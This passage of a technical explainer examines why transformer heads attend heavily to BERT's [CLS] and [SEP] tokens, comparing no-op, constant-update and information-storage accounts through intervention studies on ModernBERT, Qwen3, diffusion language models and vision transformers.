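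From the second layer on, [CLS] can pass on information it has gathered. But heads attend to it most in the early layers, when it has had the least chance to gather any. In the two film reviews that Modarressi and colleagues analyzed, [CLS] drew mostly on itself in the first few layers. [CLS] more plausibly stores information in fine-tuned models, where Sun and Marasović found that it kept its effective attention.

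Even a fixed vector can pass on information if its weight varies. Suppose a head gives [CLS] a weight of 0.9 when it updates nouns and 0.1 when it updates verbs. It then adds nine times as much of the transformed [CLS] vector to nouns as to verbs, and later layers could use that difference to tell them apart. This works only if the transformed vector is long enough to have an effect, so it doesn't apply when the update is near zero.

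### [SEP] as a store or a link between sentences

[SEP]'s starting vector also contains nothing about the words, but its position and segment label vary. In the umbrella example, the first [SEP] is the sixth token and marks the end of the first passage. A token that attends to it could learn where that passage ends, which is information about the layout.

[SEP] would have to gather content from the words in order to store it. Over 90% of its attention goes to the [SEP] tokens, which makes this unlikely but does not rule it out.

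Kovaleva and colleagues suggested that the special tokens also help BERT relate two sentences. The 90% figure includes attention to the other [SEP], so attention between the two separators could in principle transfer summaries of their passages. But each separator would first have to contain a summary. [SEP] is also less necessary as a boundary marker, because every token already has a segment label.

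Heavy attention to [SEP] can arise without a need to relate two sentences, though BERT may still use some of this attention for that purpose. [SEP] draws heavy attention even in the single sentences of SST-2, where it should draw less if it mainly served to compare passages. This pattern could be left over from pretraining on paired passages, so RoBERTa is better evidence, because its attention stripes arose without next-sentence prediction. Heavily attended tokens also appear in image models, which have no sentences to compare.

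Researchers can look for stored information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the text from a token's vector. If a probe could recover the topic of a passage from [SEP], that would show that the vector contains the topic, but not that other tokens use it.

The experiments on ModernBERT in *Deneb-Vritra* illustrate the difference between containing information and using it. The model under study, Laya, chooses between answer options that each have a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, one version of the model followed the name in 58.8% of cases, while another version, which had seen randomized names in training, did so in only 10.9%. A probe could identify the name equally well in both versions, to within 0.1 percentage points at every layer, so the second version mostly didn't act on information that was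 just as available to it. Showing that a token's information matters therefore requires an intervention, such as moving the names.

### Blocking the closing separator in ModernBERT

Laya's input contains a question, the answer options and a text, with a [SEP] after each part. A [MASK] token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from that token's final vector. In an average input of 101 tokens, the closing [SEP] receives 5.8% of the [MASK] tokens' attention, almost six times an even share.

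The researchers blocked the markers' attention to both the text and the closing [SEP] by setting the scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights exactly zero. Accuracy on 320 questions was 90.3% with and without the block, even when the block covered all 28 layers.

The markers therefore don't have to collect a summary of the text directly from the closing [SEP]. They don't seem to need that token as a default target for attention either. The second conclusion is weaker because the text and the closing [SEP] together received only about 23% of the markers' attention. Blocking both raises the remaining weights by a factor of about 1.3 on average, whereas blocking a token with a weight of 0.9 raises them tenfold.

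The result doesn't rule out several indirect routes by which information could reach the markers. The questions are about the text, so information from the text must still reach them, and the researchers conclude that the option names and descriptions carry it. These tokens could still attend to the closing [SEP], so [SEP] may have contributed. Laya also has two extra layers after ModernBERT, in which the markers could still attend to everything. Skipping those layers lowered accuracy only to 89.4%, but each route might compensate for the loss of the other. The experiment never blocked the closing [SEP] on its own.

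### Special tokens as fixed reference points

*What are you sinking?* (2025) proposes that heavily attended tokens are reference points. Attention scores depend on the angles between queries and keys, and the paper argues that a model needs fixed points to keep these angles consistent. Left-to-right models such as Llama typically use the first token as their reference point. In the paper's account, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa have two reference points and switch from one to the other when attention shifts from the opening token to the closing token in deeper layers.

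The paper tests this on Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. In XLM-RoBERTa-large, 77 of the 384 heads specialize in a single token, which is always the start or end marker. This pattern is also consistent with the no-op reading, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

A more specific measure is "directional influence", which the paper defines as the average cosine similarity between a reference token's value vector and the change in the other tokens' vectors. It is 0.98 in XLM-RoBERTa's middle layer. The scale is uncertain, because two layers of Qwen2.5-7B score exactly 0.5000. The paper may have rescaled the cosine so that 0.5 means "at right angles", which would explain those scores and make 0.98 equivalent to a cosine of about 0.96.

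Either way, the updates in that layer point almost entirely in the direction of the reference token. That would fit a constant update, but cosine doesn't measure length, so the updates could also be very short. A few outlier dimensions shared by all tokens could also produce a high cosine.

It is also unclear what a reference point would do that a bias could not. Suppose a head adds the same vector c to every token. If we ignore layer normalization, a head in the next layer computes the query

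q_i = (x_i + c) W_Q + b_Q = x_i W_Q + (c W_Q + b_Q)

In the queries, the vector c acts like a change to the query bias, which raises or lowers the scores of certain keys for every token. In the keys, it changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which softmax cancels. In the values, it acts like a change to the value bias. BERT already has all three biases, so it doesn't need an attention head to supply them. Fesser and colleagues also note that a perfectly shared update leaves the spread of the tokens around their mean unchanged.

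The vector becomes more useful if its weight varies between tokens or if the vector itself changes with the text. In either case, the head passes on information, and the token is no longer only a fixed reference point.

The paper notes that removing attention to these tokens often harms a model, and cites this as support for its account. The no-op reading predicts the same harm, because the attention then goes to tokens with longer vectors. The paper's own removal test measures how the attention distributions change, not whether the model's answers get worse. A better way to separate the explanations is to change the token's value vector while leaving the attention to it in place.

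### Three ways to intervene

Let a be the weight on the default token and f its transformed vector. Let r be the average of the other tokens' transformed vectors, with their weights scaled up to sum to 1. The head's output is then

output = a f + (1 − a) r

An experimenter can set f to zero, replace it with the vector from another text, or block the attention so that a becomes zero. The expected effects on a head that relies heavily on the default token are:

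| Intervention | Near-zero update | Constant update | Token stores information about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set f to zero | Little change | Change | Change |
| Use f from another text | Little change | Little change | Change |
| Block the attention | Change | Change | Change |

Blocking the attention cannot separate the three explanations, because it also raises the other tokens' contribution from (1 − a) r to r.

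Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, examine the case where f is zero. The output is then (1 − a) r, so 1 − a works like a gate on the head. They show that this gate has the same sigmoid form as the explicit gates in gated attention:

1 − a = sigmoid(ln(sum of exp(score) over the other tokens) − score of the default token)

A default token that stores nothing can still be important, because the attention to it controls how much the head contributes. The head contributes more when the other tokens match the query well and less when they don't.

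### Zeroing the first token's value in left-to-right models

Fu and colleagues tested this in Qwen3, a left-to-right language model, by setting the first token's value vector to zero. They did this once in all heads and once only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention on average. The table shows average scores on nine tests:

| Model | Unchanged | Zeroed in heads above 75% | Zeroed in all heads |
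|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

In the heads that attend most to the first token, that token's value vector has little effect. None of the nine scores for the 8B model changed by more than 1.5 points. This is what we would expect if the update were near zero, and it is evidence against both a constant update and storage in these heads.

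Fu and colleagues call the loss from zeroing all heads negligible, but the smaller model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 75.4 to 50.3 (last column). The first token must therefore add something useful in heads that attend to it less.

That contribution can't be stored information about the rest of the text. In a left-to-right model, the first token cannot attend to any later token, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own identity and position. If every input starts with the same token, the vector is identical for every input. The loss therefore shows that a vector can be useful to a model even if it contains no information about the later text.

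For the same reason, these experiments cannot rule out that BERT stores information in its special tokens. [CLS] and [SEP] can attend to the whole text, so BERT could learn to use them in a way that is impossible for the first token in Qwen3.

### Heads with similar attention but different effects

High attention to a default token does not mean that a head is dispensable. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a left-to-right model that processes video, audio and text. Removing a head with an average weight of 0.755 on the default token raised the score by 1.36 points, but removing another with a weight of 0.776 lowered it by 3.91 points. Each figure sums the changes on two subsets of the test, so the average changes may be only half as large.

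Yoo and colleagues conclude that the default token's value vector carries functional information, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because removing a head also removes the information it takes from other tokens. A head that puts a weight of 0.776 on the default token still gives 22% of its attention to the rest of the input. Such a head may do nothing for most tokens but matter for a few, as Clark and colleagues proposed for head 8-10.

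They also weakened the attention to the default token by zeroing the largest coordinate of its key. Accuracy on two video tests fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. They take this as evidence that the key carries useful information. It does in the sense that it attracts the queries, but weakening a pure no-op would cause the same drop in accuracy, because the model could no longer use the default.

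In another experiment, closer to BERT's situation, they let the default token attend to later tokens, starting at the layer where it first receives heavy attention and ending at the second-to-last layer. The heads' outputs for that token stayed nearly identical, and accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points across four comparisons. Access to the text is therefore not enough to make a default token store useful information. But the model did not have this access during training, whereas BERT did.

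### Models that read in both directions

Masked diffusion language models are closer to BERT in this respect. They generate text by repeatedly filling in masked words, and every token can attend to the whole input. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, also attend heavily to a few tokens, often masked ones. The positions of these tokens change between generation steps.

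Their value vectors are short, but not close to zero. The average length is 2.36 in LLaDA, compared with 7.60 for other tokens, and 3.15 in Dream, compared with 7.79. If a head in LLaDA gave 90% of its attention weight to a vector of length 2.36 and the rest to vectors of length 7.60, its output would have a length of at least 1.36. But these are averages over heads, and the vectors may be much shorter in the heads that use these tokens as defaults.

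Zhang and colleagues then trained diffusion models with an extra token that could attend only to itself. It could therefore store nothing about the text. They also tried a version in which its value vector was always zero, so that it could not add a constant vector either. The table shows averages over five language tests for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
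| No extra token | 38.7 |
| Extra token with a learned value | 46.8 |
| Extra token with a value of zero | 46.9 |

The extra token helped just as much when it added nothing. It worked about equally well at the start and the end of the input, and adding two or four such tokens brought little further gain. This is strong evidence that a bidirectional model can benefit from a pure no-op.

Some of the gain may have come from starting with the weights of a left-to-right model, which had probably already learned to use a fixed default. A model trained from scratch also improved on most tests, but its score on one science test fell from 25.1 to 22.4. An extra token is less necessary in BERT, which already has [CLS] and [SEP].

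Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, image models that, like BERT, let every token attend to every other. By their bound, attention concentrated entirely on one token can be a no-op only if that token's value vector is near zero; otherwise it is a broadcast. They found both in DINOv2. In the early and middle layers, many heavily attended tokens had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while in the deeper layers, others had value vectors of normal length.

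Fesser and colleagues then applied all three interventions. For tokens with short vectors, swapping in a vector from another image made as little difference as setting the vector to zero. For tokens with longer vectors, setting the vector to zero changed the model's final representations considerably, but swapping in one from another image changed them much less. Most of what these tokens add is therefore a constant update that is the same for every image, not stored information.

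In another image model, which Fesser and colleagues trained, adding a gate to the heads reduced the number of near-zero defaults from 0.25 to 0 per image but raised the number of broadcasting tokens from 0.09 to 3.80. If BERT behaves similarly, the gated version that Bondarenko and colleagues trained may still attend to [SEP] to add a shared vector, even though its gate gives it an easier way to output zero.

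### Which findings carry over to BERT

These models differ from BERT in what their default tokens can attend to, and most of them also normalize at a different point in the layer:

| Study | Model | Can the default token attend to the whole input? | Normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What are you sinking?* | XLM-RoBERTa, BERT | Yes | After the heads |
| *Deneb-Vritra* | ModernBERT | Yes | Before the heads |
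| Fesser and colleagues | Vision transformers | Yes | Before the heads |
| Zhang and colleagues | Diffusion language models | Yes, except the added token | Before the heads |
| Fu and colleagues | Qwen3 | No | Before the heads |
| Yoo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni | No, except in one experiment | Before the heads |

The need for a default carries over best, because it follows from softmax, which all these models share. So does the bound that Fesser and colleagues proved. Evidence against storage carries over better from the image and diffusion models than from Qwen3, because storage was impossible in Qwen3. But images have no counterpart to a separator between two passages.

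The position of layer normalization affects whether a default token's vector stays the same from text to text. Sun and colleagues explain how the vector stays the same in left-to-right models that normalize before the heads. An early layer gives the default token extreme values in a few coordinates, and the residual connection carries them through most of the network. In Llama 2 7B, the values appear in the fourth of 64 blocks (counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately) and disappear in the 62nd.

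Before each block, normalization divides the vector by its length. If the extreme values have a length of 1,000 and the part that depends on the text has a length of 10, the text-dependent part makes up only about 1% of the normalized vector's length. The heads therefore receive nearly the same input in every text. Sun and colleagues describe such vectors as implicit parameters of the model.

BERT normalizes the residual sum after each attention or feed-forward block, so an extreme value can't travel along the residual connection at its full size. The extreme outliers that Bondarenko and colleagues described were in layers 10 and 11, while attention to [SEP] is high from layer 5 onward. If [SEP]'s vector is nearly constant in the middle layers, that may instead be because it attends mostly to [SEP] tokens. Confirming this would require measurements on BERT itself.

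### Constant update or near-zero update

A nearly constant [SEP] vector would be evidence against the idea that [SEP] stores information, but not evidence that attending to it adds a constant update rather than a near-zero one. Each head multiplies the vector by its own matrices, so the same [SEP] vector can become a long vector in one head and a very short one in another.

A near-zero update works best with a constant input. The bias b_V normally has to be cancelled by x W_V, and W_V is the same for every text. If x varied between texts in a way that affected the head's values, the two would cancel in some texts but not in others. A constant input therefore makes both kinds of no-op more reliable.

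The length of the transformed vector is a better guide, and Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements suggest that the heads that attend most to [SEP] make a near-zero update. The results for Qwen3 and the diffusion models also show that a heavily attended token can serve its function without adding anything. But Prasanna and colleagues' length-weighted maps suggest that some of BERT's important heads add large vectors from the special tokens.

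In the image models, such vectors were mostly the same for every input. This may also be true of [SEP], but BERT was trained on pairs of passages, which could have made the vector depend on the text. Replacing [SEP]'s value vector in these heads with one from another text, ideally with the separator in the same position, would show whether it depends on the text.
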